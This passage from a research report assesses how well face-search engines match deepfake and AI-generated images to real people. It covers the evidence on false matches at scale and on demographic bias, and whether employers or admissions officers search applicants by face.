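The exception is a tool that redraws the whole picture. When Tamboli and colleagues gave ChatGPT the complete photo and asked for a professional headshot, the new face scored only 0.39 on average. They call this "identity drift", because the model changed people's features to suit the request, for example by making a face more symmetrical. In a further trial, the service was given only the hair, clothes and background and had to invent the face, and the average fell to 0.12. Redrawn faces therefore matched the real person much better than invented ones, but scored only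 about half as high as images with the original face put back.

A score of 0.39 would still pass all the thresholds in the worked example, although a threshold for one network does not carry over exactly to another. The score is also an average, so many individual faces must have scored lower. Human judges were much less bothered by the drift. In a study with ten participants, the headshots that the service made from the full photos scored 4.72 out of 5 for keeping the person's identity. A fake can therefore be clearly recognizable to the victim's colleagues and still be hard for a search engine to find.

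### Pictures from an image generator

An ordinary image generator has no information about a private person's face, so the maker has to supply photos. Some methods retrain the generator on a handful of them. Others leave it unchanged and feed in features from a reference photo as it generates the image. *No Way To Steal My Face* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven generators of both types on 50 people. The similarity between the generated faces and the real photos, averaged over three recognition networks, ranged from 0.33 for the weakest generator to 0.68 for the strongest.

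The quick methods, which skip retraining, were at both ends of that range, so speed alone does not explain a weak likeness. The choice of recognition network also made a large difference. For the same faces from one generator, the average was 0.50 with ArcFace, 0.56 with VGGFace and 0.69 with FaceNet. The same fake could therefore rank much higher in an engine built on one network than in an engine built on another.

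The most informative figures for face search come from Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026). *IDDM* examines whether people can be recognised from AI portraits they share of themselves. The team retrained an image generator on photos of 50 people from each of two public collections, then compared its pictures with other photos of the same people that were not used in training. This resembles a face search in which a stranger uploads a portrait that the maker of a fake never saw.

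The average score was 0.69 when the researchers asked for "a photo of" the person and 0.48 when they asked for "a dslr portrait", a phrase that steers the generator towards the look of a professional camera. They then set the threshold so that one pair of strangers in 10,000 would pass as the same person. In one collection, seven recognition networks accepted an average of 94 percent of the plain photos and 69 percent of the portraits as the real person. Acceptance rates were fairly similar across networks for the plain photos, but ranged from 30 to 86 percent for the portraits.

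Changes of appearance lowered the similarity score less than one might expect. Pictures of the person with a hat, glasses or red hair scored between 0.54 and 0.58. A lighter form of retraining called LoRA, which adds a small file to the generator instead of changing all of it, gave 0.62 for plain photos but only 0.16 for portraits, which is about what two strangers might score.

All these rates count only the pictures in which a face detector found a face, which in the same collection were 57 percent of the plain photos and 50 percent of the portraits. Of every 100 plain photos generated, about 54 had a detectable face and matched the person, and of every 100 portraits, about 35 did. The share is probably higher among fakes in circulation, because someone who wants a picture to pass for a particular woman will throw away the failures and post one that looks like her.

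### Turned heads, poor copies, video and chance resemblance

A face-search engine can't match a picture in which its detector finds no face, such as one that cuts off the victim's head or shows her facing away from the camera. Many other pictures fall between that and a clear frontal view, including profiles, tilted heads and faces half hidden by hair or a hand, and the experiments provide little evidence about them. Korshunov and Marcel's recordings show people facing the camera, and Tamboli and colleagues deliberately chose front-facing photos. The match rates above are therefore best read as rates for clear, front-facing faces.

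Poor image quality does little to prevent a match. Korshunov and Marcel also made a rougher set of fakes, with faces of 64 by 64 pixels. VGG accepted 88.8 percent of them as the real person and FaceNet 94.4 percent, almost the same as for the sharper set. Dai and colleagues compressed, resized, blurred and cropped generated portraits, as happens when people copy a picture from site to site. The average score dropped by 0.03 or less in 15 of the 16 combinations, and the largest drop, after blurring, was 0.09. All of those portraits had already received some protective treatment, so applying the result to untreated ones is an inference, though a reasonable one.

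An engine that indexes video frames gets many chances to match the same face. Tariq, Jeon and Woo (2021), in *Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?*, sent frames from fake videos to commercial services that name the celebrity in a picture. Averaging the scores of several consecutive frames made little difference, presumably because neighbouring frames show nearly the same view. Having many different pictures helped more. Microsoft's service gave the right name for only 21 percent of 5,638 face-swap pictures, but with about 97 fakes of each of the 58 celebrities, it recognised every celebrity at least once. A woman is therefore easier to find than the rate for a single picture suggests if dozens of fakes of her are online, or if an engine takes many frames from a long video.

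A generated face can also resemble someone by accident. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* cites research on six synthetic face-recognition systems, in which generated faces could be matched to real people in the training data. In the experiments by Tariq and colleagues, Amazon's service named a celebrity for 42 percent of the 180 portraits that blended two celebrities' faces into a person who does not exist.

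An image generator could therefore produce a nude picture of nobody real that a face-search engine scores as similar to a real woman's portrait. No one would have intended to depict her, and she could never find the person responsible, but an employer looking at the results could not tell the picture from one made to depict her. People may also disagree with the software about whether the faces look alike. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* cites evidence that human judgements of identity differ from computed similarity, although that research used pictures made with older techniques.

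### From one comparison to billions

Nearly all these experiments are one-to-one tests, in which the system compares two pictures and checks only whether their score passes a threshold. In a face search, a fake must also outscore pictures of strangers who look like the victim.

False matches increase with the number of faces searched. If one pair of strangers in 10,000 passes the match threshold, a search among 112 people will produce a false match about once in 90 searches, while a search among a billion faces will produce about 100,000 every time. A swapped face that scores 0.8 should still rank near the top, but a generated face that scores 0.4 may rank below thousands of lookalikes.

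Dai and colleagues ran a search as well as one-to-one tests, using a gallery of 112 people. The right person ranked first for 88 percent of the plain photos and 91 percent of the portraits, even though the portraits resembled their subjects much less. In a gallery that small, a weak resemblance is enough to rank first, so these figures cannot predict the results of a search on PimEyes, which claims to index 10 billion images.

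The celebrity services that Tariq and colleagues tested are closer to face-search engines, since each compares a face with a large commercial database. Their paper's best-known figure, a success rate of 78 percent, comes from reenactment, in which software animates a real photo of the celebrity and keeps the celebrity's own face. The rates for face swaps were much lower. Amazon's service gave the right name for 11 percent of the 5,638 swaps, Microsoft's for 21 percent and that of Naver, a South Korean company, for 2 percent. For 5,000 face pictures taken from fakes of 50 female celebrities that were already circulating online, the rates were 11, 6 and 5 percent.

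This is partly because some of the services withhold uncertain answers. The researchers observed that Amazon's service named nobody when its confidence was below about 55 percent, and Microsoft's when it was below about 70 percent. Naver's always gave a name, often that of an unrelated Korean celebrity. Many of the fakes that Amazon's service failed to name were still rated more than 80 percent similar to a real photo of the celebrity by its separate one-to-one comparison. An engine that shows users its weaker matches, as FaceCheck.ID does with its "uncertain" and "weak" labels, might list such a fake where a celebrity service returns nothing.

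These results show that the match rate can be above 90 percent in one-to-one tests and far lower in a search. They are also five years old, and both face swapping and face recognition have improved since, so they do not show that today's engines miss most swaps.

None of the studies described here tested a live face-search engine with fakes of consenting people. Such a test would not need sexual images, because an engine compares only faces. Researchers could swap volunteers' faces into ordinary street scenes and post the results on pages that an engine is known to crawl. After a few months, they could search with portraits that weren't used to make the fakes, and record how many fakes came up and how far down the list. Until someone does this, the chance that an indexed fake matches its victim (*c* in the formula for the risk of losing a job) is well supported for clear face swaps in one-to-one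 tests and uncertain for everything else.

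## How accurate face search is

Face search is close to perfectly accurate in government tests, but journalists who try the public engines keep finding strangers in their results. Both findings can be right, because the government tests use different photos and far smaller collections. People also use "match" to mean any face in the results, a face that scored above a threshold, or a person whose identity someone has established.

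### Candidate, match and identity

A candidate is any face in the results list, even if the engine has never indexed the person searched for. A match is a candidate whose similarity score reaches the threshold. Identity means that both pictures show the same person, which no score can establish alone. Someone has to confirm it with other evidence, such as a name on the page, a date and place that fit, or a visible scar.

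Patrick Grother tests face recognition software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) gave the example of a search that returns eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. A user whose policy is to review up to eight candidates would look at all of them. With the same photos and software, a threshold of 3.0 would leave only the top candidate, because the second scored 2.998.

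A score also means little unless the reader knows which program produced it. Grother compared two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 program from Paravision scored them at 0.41, a strong match, since fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would score that high. A 2014 program from NEC gave them a higher score, 0.56, but this was a failed match, because one pair of strangers in 500 would score that high. Even with the same network, a threshold may stop working when the software around it changes. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), a study of face recognition benchmarks, warns that its thresholds do not carry over to a different face detector or a different way of cropping the face.

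FaceCheck.ID labels scores of 90 and above a "certain match", but no one can interpret that label without a false-match rate. A score of 90 is a position on the company's own scale, and it doesn't guarantee that such results are right nine times in ten. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 review of the field, makes the same point about the confidence levels that face recognition programs display.

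British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. To identify someone from the candidates a search returns, a trained operator compares the faces by eye, an investigating officer checks the operator's conclusion, and both must look for other evidence, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. Someone who looks up an acquaintance on a public engine gets only a list of candidates, without these checks.

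### Missed matches and false matches

NIST measures a search in two ways, depending on whether the person is in the gallery, its word for the collection that the software searches. In its notation, *N* is the number of people in the gallery, *R* the number of candidates that someone examines and *T* the threshold. The missed-match rate, which NIST calls the false negative identification rate, covers searches for people who are there:

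$$\mathrm{FNIR}(N,R,T)=\frac{\text{searches that fail to return the right person}}{\text{all searches for people in the gallery}}$$

The false-match rate per search, or false positive identification rate, covers searches for people who are not there:

$$\mathrm{FPIR}(N,T)=\frac{\text{searches that return anyone at or above }T}{\text{all searches for people not in the gallery}}$$

A stricter threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones, so neither rate means much without the other. NIST therefore reports results for two settings. For identification, it sets the threshold so that 0.3 percent of searches for people who are not in the database return a candidate. For investigation, there is no threshold, and a miss means that the right person did not rank first. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* explains that every investigation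 search returns a candidate. If the person is not in the database, that candidate is always wrong.

These definitions measure whether the software finds the person, but a victim of a synthetic intimate image needs to know whether it finds one particular picture. If a recruiter searches for Ines and the engine ranks her staff portrait first, the search counts as a success by NIST's standard for investigation, whether the fake ranks second or four-hundredth.

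### What NIST's tests have found

Grother told his audience in June 2026 that face search will succeed "100% of the time" if the user has a recent, leading program, the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old (he left the number of years as "X"), and the image is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. He added caveats about twins, covered faces, attacks and demographic differences. A synthetic intimate image is manipulated by definition, so it doesn't meet these conditions, though nudifying a photo can leave the face unchanged.

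He demonstrated the claim on himself. He added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten programs, using photos taken between 2003 and 2021. The portrait ranked first, with a high score, when he searched with a photo in full profile, another in heavy shadow and a driving licence picture taken 17 years after the portrait. In his similar demonstration with programs from about 2023, no successful search used a photo with the head turned more than 60 degrees. Three photos still caused trouble in 2026. The portrait ranked first for one of them, but with a weak score. For another, only one program found it, in 15th place, and for the third it was not in the first 50. One man's photos can't establish an error rate, but they suggest that a turned head or bad light now gives people little protection.

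The Federation of American Scientists quotes NIST's error rates up to early 2025. The best program, searching 1.6 million mugshots at the 0.3 percent setting, missed the right person about once in 2,000 searches, a fifth of the best error rate in 2020. But accuracy depends heavily on conditions. When the program that leads on mugshots matched airport kiosk photos with visa portraits, it missed about one person in 30, roughly 18 times its usual rate.

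*FRVT 1:N Identification*, by the software company Neurotechnology, reports NIST's results from March 2023 by type of photo. The table gives the lowest missed-match rate that any program achieved in each test.

| Photos compared | Gallery | Missed, with threshold | Missed, not ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 12 million | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Two mugshots | 1.6 million | 0.10% | 0.08% |
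| Two mugshots, 12 or more years apart | 3 million | 0.20% | 0.23% |
| Webcam photo and mugshot | 1.6 million | 0.65% | 0.54% |
| Side view and mugshot | 1.6 million | 5.89% | 5.17% |
| Border photo and visa portrait | 1.6 million | 0.16% | 0.09% |
| Two border photos, 10 or more years apart | 1.6 million | 1.23% | 0.45% |
| Kiosk photo and visa portrait | 1.6 million | 4.77% | 3.87% |

The kiosk photos were difficult because travellers were looking down at a touchscreen, sometimes by more than 45 degrees, and the camera cut off part of the face of very tall or short travellers. The border photos came from cheap cameras in poor light.

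A ten-year gap between photos reduced accuracy less than a turned head did. In the better of the two tests of ageing, the miss rate was about twice that for recent mugshots, in a gallery nearly twice the size. In the other, the best program still ranked the right person first in more than 99% of searches. People therefore can't rely on ageing to keep a search from matching them to an old fake. Childhood pictures are an exception, since Grother lists children and long-term ageing among the remaining causes of error, along with injury and very poor image quality.

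The results have improved since. In March 2025, even the 11th-place program on webcam photos, from the firm Keyless, ranked the right person first in 99.93 percent of searches. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it led NIST's mugshot tests, including the one with 12 million people, and had cut its errors on border photos by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. The company did not give the error rates. Its program had already matched 99.88 percent of searches in that 12-million-person gallery in February 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

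Some past gains in measured accuracy came from changes to the test. NIST (2021) described stray images in its mugshot collection, including tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the person. Dealing with them lowered every program's miss rate.

These results may not carry over to public engines. NIST's tests are voluntary, and even good programs differ widely in accuracy. Neurotechnology's entry ranked in the top 4 percent on mugshots but missed 24 percent of kiosk photos, compared with 5 percent for the best program. The test photos also differ from those on the web. NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, all from government databases. Web photos include party and holiday snaps, but also many studio portraits of higher quality than border-camera photos.

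### Differences by sex, age and origin

In 2019, NIST published measurements of how the errors vary with sex, age, and race or country of birth. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page now gives different reasons for the variation in missed matches and in false matches. Missed matches depend mainly on the photograph. They increase when the camera underexposes dark skin, overexposes fair skin, or is at the wrong height for very tall or short people. False matches occur even between excellent portraits, because the software rates some different people's faces as similar. One possible cause is that the developers trained it on too few faces from a group to learn what distinguishes its members.

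False-match rates vary far more between demographic groups. Among the ten most accurate programs in the results that the Federation of American Scientists reviewed, the false-match rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times that for Eastern Europeans. It was 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. The top program's largest gap was between West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, with a rate 358 times as high for the women. Grother showed a similar pattern among men aged 20 to 35 for one program, which falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of Polish-born strangers but one in 1,600 pairs of Vietnamese-born strangers.

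The software may not account for all of that gap. A visa photo filed under the wrong name can make a correct match look false, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries' records. Estimates for small groups are also noisy. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5.

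The make-up of the gallery matters too. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives a formula for programs that work through a gallery one comparison at a time. If FMR (the false match rate) is the chance that a single comparison between strangers produces a match, and the gallery holds $n_j$ faces from each group $j$, then the expected number of false matches for someone from group $i$ is

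$$E_i=\sum_j \mathrm{FMR}_{ij}\,n_j$$

Suppose an index holds 500 million men's faces and 500 million women's, and false matches between a man and a woman are too rare to matter. If the false match rate is one in ten million between men and 4.6 in ten million between women, a search for a man returns 50 false matches and a search for a woman returns 230. If two-thirds of the faces are women's, the woman's total rises to about 307 and the man's falls to about 33. The gap in this example comes from the software's higher error rate for women, and it widens if the index holds more women's faces than men's, as may well be true of an engine that crawls pornography sites.

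The best evidence about a search system in everyday use comes from a British test. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, evaluated the software behind the Police National Database in what NPL (2025) calls an operational setting. When the right person was in the gallery, the software returned a match in over 99 percent of searches. When the person was not in the gallery, the software, set to a lower threshold, wrongly returned someone in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. A single accuracy figure would hide this more than hundredfold difference between the rates for white and Black people.

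Police chiefs knew that a stricter setting made fewer mistakes. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to keep the more biased system after complaining that the more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has since bought a different program, which it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. A company that sells face searches has a similar reason to keep its match threshold low, since paying customers may be disappointed when a search returns no results.

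### The arithmetic of scale

With one false-match rate for everyone, the formula for expected false matches reduces to

$$\text{expected false matches}=N\times\mathrm{FMR}$$

| Faces in the index | One false match per million comparisons | One per billion comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million (NIST's largest gallery) | 12 | 0.012 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 billion (the size PimEyes claims) | 10,000 | 10 |

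One in a million is a respectable rate for unlocking a phone; Apple claims about that for Face ID. Over a billion faces it fills the results with strangers. An expected total of one does not mean one in every search. The chance of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^N$$

which is about 63 percent when $N\times\mathrm{FMR}=1$.

The same formula can translate NIST's results to the size of a public index. A program that returns a false match in 0.3 percent of searches of 1.6 million mugshots makes about 1.9 false matches per billion comparisons. At that threshold, a search of 10 billion faces would return about 19 false matches. If the threshold had been set for the same 0.3 percent on the gallery of 12 million, there would be about 2.5. To keep false matches to 0.3 percent of searches of 10 billion faces, the program would need a false match rate of about three in ten trillion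 comparisons, and the stricter threshold would make it miss some true matches.

These figures extrapolate the test results to a gallery hundreds or thousands of times larger. NIST warns that a significant minority of programs do not follow the formula, because they adjust their scores to keep the number of false matches per search constant as the gallery grows. A public engine might use one of these programs. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* argues that when police search a whole population, accuracy could fall much further than current benchmarks suggest.

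Some features of the web make false matches more common than the formula implies. The formula assumes independent comparisons, but a lookalike with a hundred photos online can produce a hundred false matches at once. Video adds more faces, and PimEyes' director told Biometric Update in 2025 that its planned video search would cover billions of videos. Many web pictures are also tiny. Grother showed that comparing a face of 32 by 24 pixels with a larger one can give two strangers a high similarity score, and that false matches also become more common as heads turn.

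*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) notes that modern networks usually rank the right person first when that person is in the index. The danger is greatest when the person is absent and a stranger ranks first. To detect this, the study proposes checking where the top-ranked person's other photos appear in the results. If they also rank near the top, the searched person is probably in the index, but if they are scattered far down the list, the top result is probably a lookalike. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) reports that agreement among the top results is a better guide to whether the person is in the index than a score threshold.

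That method needs a gallery that records which photos show the same person. Police databases record this, but pictures scraped from the web mostly come without reliable names. Users of a public engine have to group the photos by eye, and a single picture from an obscure forum has no others to be grouped with.

### Tests of live engines, and a claim of 99.5 percent

In the best-known trial of a public engine, the New York Times searched for a dozen journalists on PimEyes in 2022, in an article the Star Tribune republished. CPO Magazine concluded from the results that masks, sunglasses and a partly turned head did not reliably hide people. PimEyes also picked people out of crowds at concerts, airports and weddings, but it sometimes returned photos of strangers from pornography sites.

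The trial could show what PimEyes finds but not what share it misses, because nobody had a full list of the pictures of those twelve people online. The Washington Post's report of a man matched across 17 years agrees with the NIST results on ageing, but it is one success among an unknown number of attempts, so it can't give a success rate either. Silverman's 2025 questionnaire to nine services did not test their accuracy.

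PimEyes has claimed an accuracy of 99.5 percent. The figure is hard to evaluate without knowing what the company counted, and the possible meanings differ enormously:

- It might be the share of searches that put the right person first, when that person is in the index. For ordinary web photos this would be a good result, but it covers neither people who are absent nor anything further down the list.
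- It might be the share of displayed results that show the right person. That would be the most useful figure for a recruiter, but it is difficult to reconcile with the strangers in the journalists' results.
- It might be the share of correct answers when the software compares two photos. If half a percent of comparisons between strangers came out as matches, a search of 10 billion images would return 50 million of them, so a test of this kind says almost nothing about a search.

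A meaningful accuracy claim would also give the size of the index, the threshold, the kind of photos in the test, and separate figures for women and men. The test photos would need to show people who were not in the network's training data. *Contamination at the Operating Point* found that overlap between the people in the training and test sets can inflate accuracy at strict thresholds about tenfold. This is a particular concern for small services that build on free academic networks and quote those networks' published scores.

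Researchers could post volunteers' pictures, both fake and ordinary, on pages that an engine crawls and measure how often it finds each kind. They could measure its false-match rate by searching for other volunteers who have no photos online. They would have to repeat the test for each engine and whenever its index or software changed.

### When the picture shows somebody else

In 2019, NIST said that a false match in a one-to-many search puts the wrong person on a list of people who "warrant further scrutiny". A search for a job applicant's face may return sexual pictures of a lookalike, as CNN Business' test did, and the applicant may lose the job as a result.

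The share of sexual results that are mistaken depends on how rare real cases are. As an invented example, suppose an employer searches for 10,000 women, ten of whom have a synthetic intimate image in the index, and the engine returns eight of those images. If one search in 20 also returns a lookalike's sexual picture, the employer sees about 508 women with an apparent sexual picture, but only eight of the pictures, or about one in 60, show the woman searched for. If only one search in 10,000 returned a lookalike, eight of nine would be genuine matches. An engine that finds most of the synthetic images can therefore still be wrong about most of the sexual pictures it returns.

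In Grother's figures, the programs generally score identical twins as the same person, so a search for one twin can return fakes of the other. No match threshold will solve this. About 0.7 percent of people in the United States have an identical twin. Same-sex fraternal twins can also score high enough to match.

The harm from police searches is better documented because arrests leave records. As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a mistaken face match. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software suggested him as a match for a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face. The police were required to find other evidence in his case but did not.

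Having a person check the result is only a partial safeguard. The Federation points out that the software often compares faces better than people do, so its mistakes tend to be difficult cases that people may be unable to correct. Large galleries make those cases harder, because the closest stranger among millions looks more like the searched person than the closest stranger among a few thousand. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) examines how this affects police line-ups. A witness asked to choose between the software's best lookalike and a few ordinary fillers may pick the lookalike for the same reason the software did. A recruiter who glances from a CV portrait to a thumbnail is in a similar position, usually without any fillers for comparison.

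A person wrongly arrested because of a face match at least learns of the accusation and can produce an alibi. If a search engine wrongly matches a woman's face to someone else's intimate picture, and she has never been the target of a fake, she has no reason to look for it. If she did find the picture, she could not truthfully ask a website to remove it as an image of herself. The woman in it may be a performer who published it willingly, or the victim of a fake, in which case the picture harms both women.

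## Whether employers and admissions officers search, and how they treat what they find

A face search can hurt an applicant's career only if someone with power over that career runs the search and holds the result against her, whether the result is a fake of her or a photo of a lookalike. Employers and admissions officers look people up online, but the documented searches use names, and there is very little evidence that they search by face. The evidence that a fake would influence them if they saw it is stronger, although most of it comes from experiments on the general public.

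### How often employers look applicants up

*Social Media Integral to Recruiting* (Express Employment Professionals, 2023) reports a Harris Poll survey of American hiring managers, conducted for the staffing company that year. The survey found that 70 percent of companies used social media to research candidates, but only 17 percent researched every candidate this way. An applicant's chance of being checked is therefore lower than 70 percent, because that figure includes companies that check only some candidates.

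A 2018 Harris survey of more than 1,000 hiring managers and personnel staff for the jobs site CareerBuilder also found that 70 percent of employers check candidates' social media profiles. Of those employers, 57 percent had found something that made them turn a candidate down (Security Magazine, *70 Percent Of Employers Check Candidates’ Social Media Profiles*, 2018). The Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM) found a lower rate at about the same time, with 43 percent of personnel professionals screening applicants through social media or online searches, up from 33 percent in 2013 (Maurer, *HR Weeds Out Applicants Through Public Social Searches*, 2016).

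The figures probably vary partly because of the questions, since a manager can answer for the whole company or only for herself. *Can social media lead to labor market discrimination?*, a French study, suggests that recruiters may also play down a practice that could be illegal. Many of the newer figures come from companies that sell screening. One of them, Ferretly, points out in *The most quoted statistic about online conduct and hiring* that the field's most quoted figure is nine years old (presumably CareerBuilder's 70 percent, which hardly changed between 2017 and 2018), and says that nobody has run a major employer study focused on social media background checks since 2020.

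Acquisti and Fong (2016), in *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*, tested how employers behave instead of relying on what they say about themselves. In 2013, they sent one application to each of 4,183 American employers, using four invented men as the applicants. They chose names that nobody else used on Facebook or LinkedIn. Each man had a Facebook profile that showed him as Christian, Muslim, gay or straight, but his CV neither mentioned this nor linked to the profile, so an employer could find out only by searching for him.

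Acquisti and Fong estimated the number of searches from two sources. Google published statistics on how often people in the United States searched for an exact phrase, and paid LinkedIn accounts showed some of the visitors to a profile. Both sources miss some searches. They concluded that at least 10.33 percent of the employers had searched, and that the likely share was 28.82 percent. In CareerBuilder's survey from the same year, 37 percent of managers said they looked up candidates on social media, most of them only occasionally.

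The estimate is 13 years old and covers technical, managerial and analytical jobs at firms with more than 15 employees. It leaves out any employer who searched only after an interview. That could matter a good deal, because employers seem to look up mostly applicants who have a real chance of the job. In the 121 cases where the researchers could tell which employer had searched, those employers invited the applicant to an interview 39.67 percent of the time, compared with 11.20 percent for all employers.

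These results give a rough check on *s*, the chance that an employer runs a face search, in the formula for the risk of losing a job. The made-up value of 5 percent would be right if about one in six of the employers who looked up the name in 2013 had also searched for the face. If one in 20 had, *s* would be about 1.4 percent. With the other values unchanged, the chance of losing at least one of twenty jobs would then fall from about 8 percent to under 3 percent.

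### What admissions officers do

Kaplan, an American test-preparation company, has surveyed college admissions officers about social media for years. In 2015, 40 percent of almost 400 officers said they visited applicants' pages, but 89 percent of those did so rarely, according to Schaffhauser (2016), in *Admissions Officers Turn to Social Media for Fuller Picture of Student Applicants*. So fewer than one officer in 20 checked often. In addition, 29 percent said they googled applicants. The share who looked at social media fell to 35 percent in 2017 and 29 percent in 2018, according to Wegner (2018), in *College Admissions*.

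Kaplan's *College Admissions Officers Think It's OK to Visit Applicants' Social Media* (2024) reports that in 2023, 67 percent of admissions officers considered applicants' posts on apps such as Instagram and TikTok "fair game" in deciding whom to admit, though only 28 percent had looked at them. Kaplan presents the 67 percent as a marked rise from 57 percent five years earlier, but Wegner reported more than two-thirds in April 2018, so the trend depends on which survey round is used as the baseline.

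Many admissions officers who check applicants' social media have found something that counted against an applicant. In 2015, 37 percent said what they found had helped a candidate, and about as many said it had done harm. In a survey round during the pandemic, 38 percent of those who checked reported a positive effect and 57 percent a negative one, according to Poets & Quants' *Social Media is Now ‘Fair Game’ in College Admissions*. These are shares of officers who could recall such a case, and each may have been recalling one applicant among thousands.

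A face search would be harder for an admissions officer than for a recruiter. American college applications normally don't include a photo, and many applicants are 17, so PimEyes' ban on searches of minors should block searches for them. Graduate schools and scholarship committees would face fewer obstacles because they deal with adults and often interview them by video.

### Whether anyone searches by face

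All these figures concern searches of names and social media accounts. A recruiter who reads Ines's Instagram page will not come across the unlabelled fake on the forum. The published results also don't show how many employers search by photo.

There seems to be no reported case of an employer or admissions officer running a face search on an applicant. But *Face Recognition in the Hands of Stalkers, Harassers, and Vigilantes*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, warns that background checks for jobs, home leases and credit "might begin to include face recognition scans as a standard practice". POGO is particularly worried about false matches from pornographic websites.

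Some of the marketing is aimed at business users. Mazi (2026), in *Face Search*, recommends the service of that name to "business owners, professionals, and decision-makers", without mentioning hiring. The service costs $7 for two searches or $29 for 20, but a free preview shows whether any matches are likely, so a manager could check that much without paying. Tools for Humans' *FaceCheck.ID Review*, an entry in a software directory, lists hiring managers and recruiters among the engine's ideal users. FaceCheck.ID's own terms forbid its use in hiring, and the entry shows only that someone has thought of this use, not that employers do it.

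Face search may be more likely to enter hiring through identity checks. Employers increasingly worry about fake applicants. Ferretly cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that one in four candidate profiles worldwide will be fake by 2028, and a 2026 survey in which 89 percent of hiring managers planned to add background checks or identity verification within two years. An ordinary identity check compares a selfie with the applicant's own passport or driving licence and returns no web pages. But a recruiter who suspects that an applicant's photo is stolen has a good reason to search for it elsewhere, and a face-search engine would return everything else it has indexed with that face.

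Acquisti and Fong anticipated image searches in 2013. Their four invented applicants shared one photo of a model, so the researchers added invisible noise to keep Google's reverse image search from listing the copies as similar. The noise would probably not fool a face-search engine.

### What the law and the engines' terms allow

In the United States, the main limit on such searches is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which covers reports on job applicants as well as borrowers. It applies when an employer buys a report from a consumer reporting agency, a company that gathers or evaluates information about people to supply to others. The employer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it wants a report, and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. Afterwards it must name the agency so she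 can dispute the contents.

The agency must also follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and it would be hard to show that it had done so if it passed on a list of lookalikes from a face search. It generally may not report unfavourable information more than seven years old, except for jobs that pay $75,000 or more. An applicant would have several grounds for complaint if an old fake image of them appeared in such a report.

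Applicants have rights under the Act when an employer pays an outside service to run the search, but not when a recruiter runs it herself. The Enterprise's *Social media becoming major tool used by HR professionals in hiring process* describes a 2023 Harris Poll that distinguished between companies that research candidates themselves and those that pay an outside service.

Face-search companies try to distance themselves from employment screening. The disclaimer on FaceCheck.ID's *Find People Online by Photo* denies that the company is a consumer reporting agency and warns users never to rely on a face search alone. The terms of Facefinder, a small app, bar the use of its results for employment, housing, tenancy, credit or insurance decisions. Swipejobs, a company in the hiring business, has a similar rule for one of its information products. Its *Permitted Use* forbids customers to use the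 product to decide on hiring, promotion, retention or reassignment, and directs them to a proper reporting agency instead.

A disclaimer is not a complete defence. In 2012, Spokeo, a people-search company, paid $800,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had marketed profiles to recruiters without following the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Spokeo had already stated in its terms that it was not a consumer reporting agency. A face-search company might face similar charges if it marketed its service to employers while forbidding employment use.

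PimEyes' rules on searching for other people have not always been consistent. According to Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on ‘ethical use’ of facial recognition search site*, Gobronidze said in 2022 that users could search for their own face or the face of someone who had consented. Under that rule, an employer could search for applicants who gave permission. The terms that Blackburn quoted in her 2025 letter are stricter, with PimEyes "intended solely for personal use" and any search for another person prohibited. An employer who searched for an applicant would break those terms, but the worst PimEyes itself is likely to do is close the account.

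The U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has cautioned firms about online searches that reveal traits such as religion, which they may not use in hiring. According to Acquisti and Fong, lawyers generally think that the search itself is probably legal and that the risk lies in how the employer uses the results. Illinois also requires private companies to get a person's written release before obtaining their biometric data. The Cook County State's Attorney's *Data Privacy Alert* (2024) discusses PimEyes under that law. It is less clear whether a recruiter "obtains" biometric data by uploading a photo, since the engine computes the face template and the recruiter sees only pictures and links.

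European law is much stricter on paper. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits anyone from processing biometric data to identify a person unless an exception applies. A face template counts as biometric data, though an ordinary photo in a personnel file does not. The employer chooses whom to search for and why, so it would probably share responsibility for the template that the engine makes at its request. Explicit consent is the exception most likely to help the employer, but European regulators doubt that job applicants can consent freely, because they may fear losing the job if they refuse. The GDPR gives the same protection to information about a person's sex life, so employers have another reason not to look for sexual pictures.

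### Why a rejected applicant rarely learns of a search

Many applicants never hear back. In Acquisti and Fong's experiment, 69 percent of employers did not respond to the application. Employers who do reject someone seldom have to explain why.

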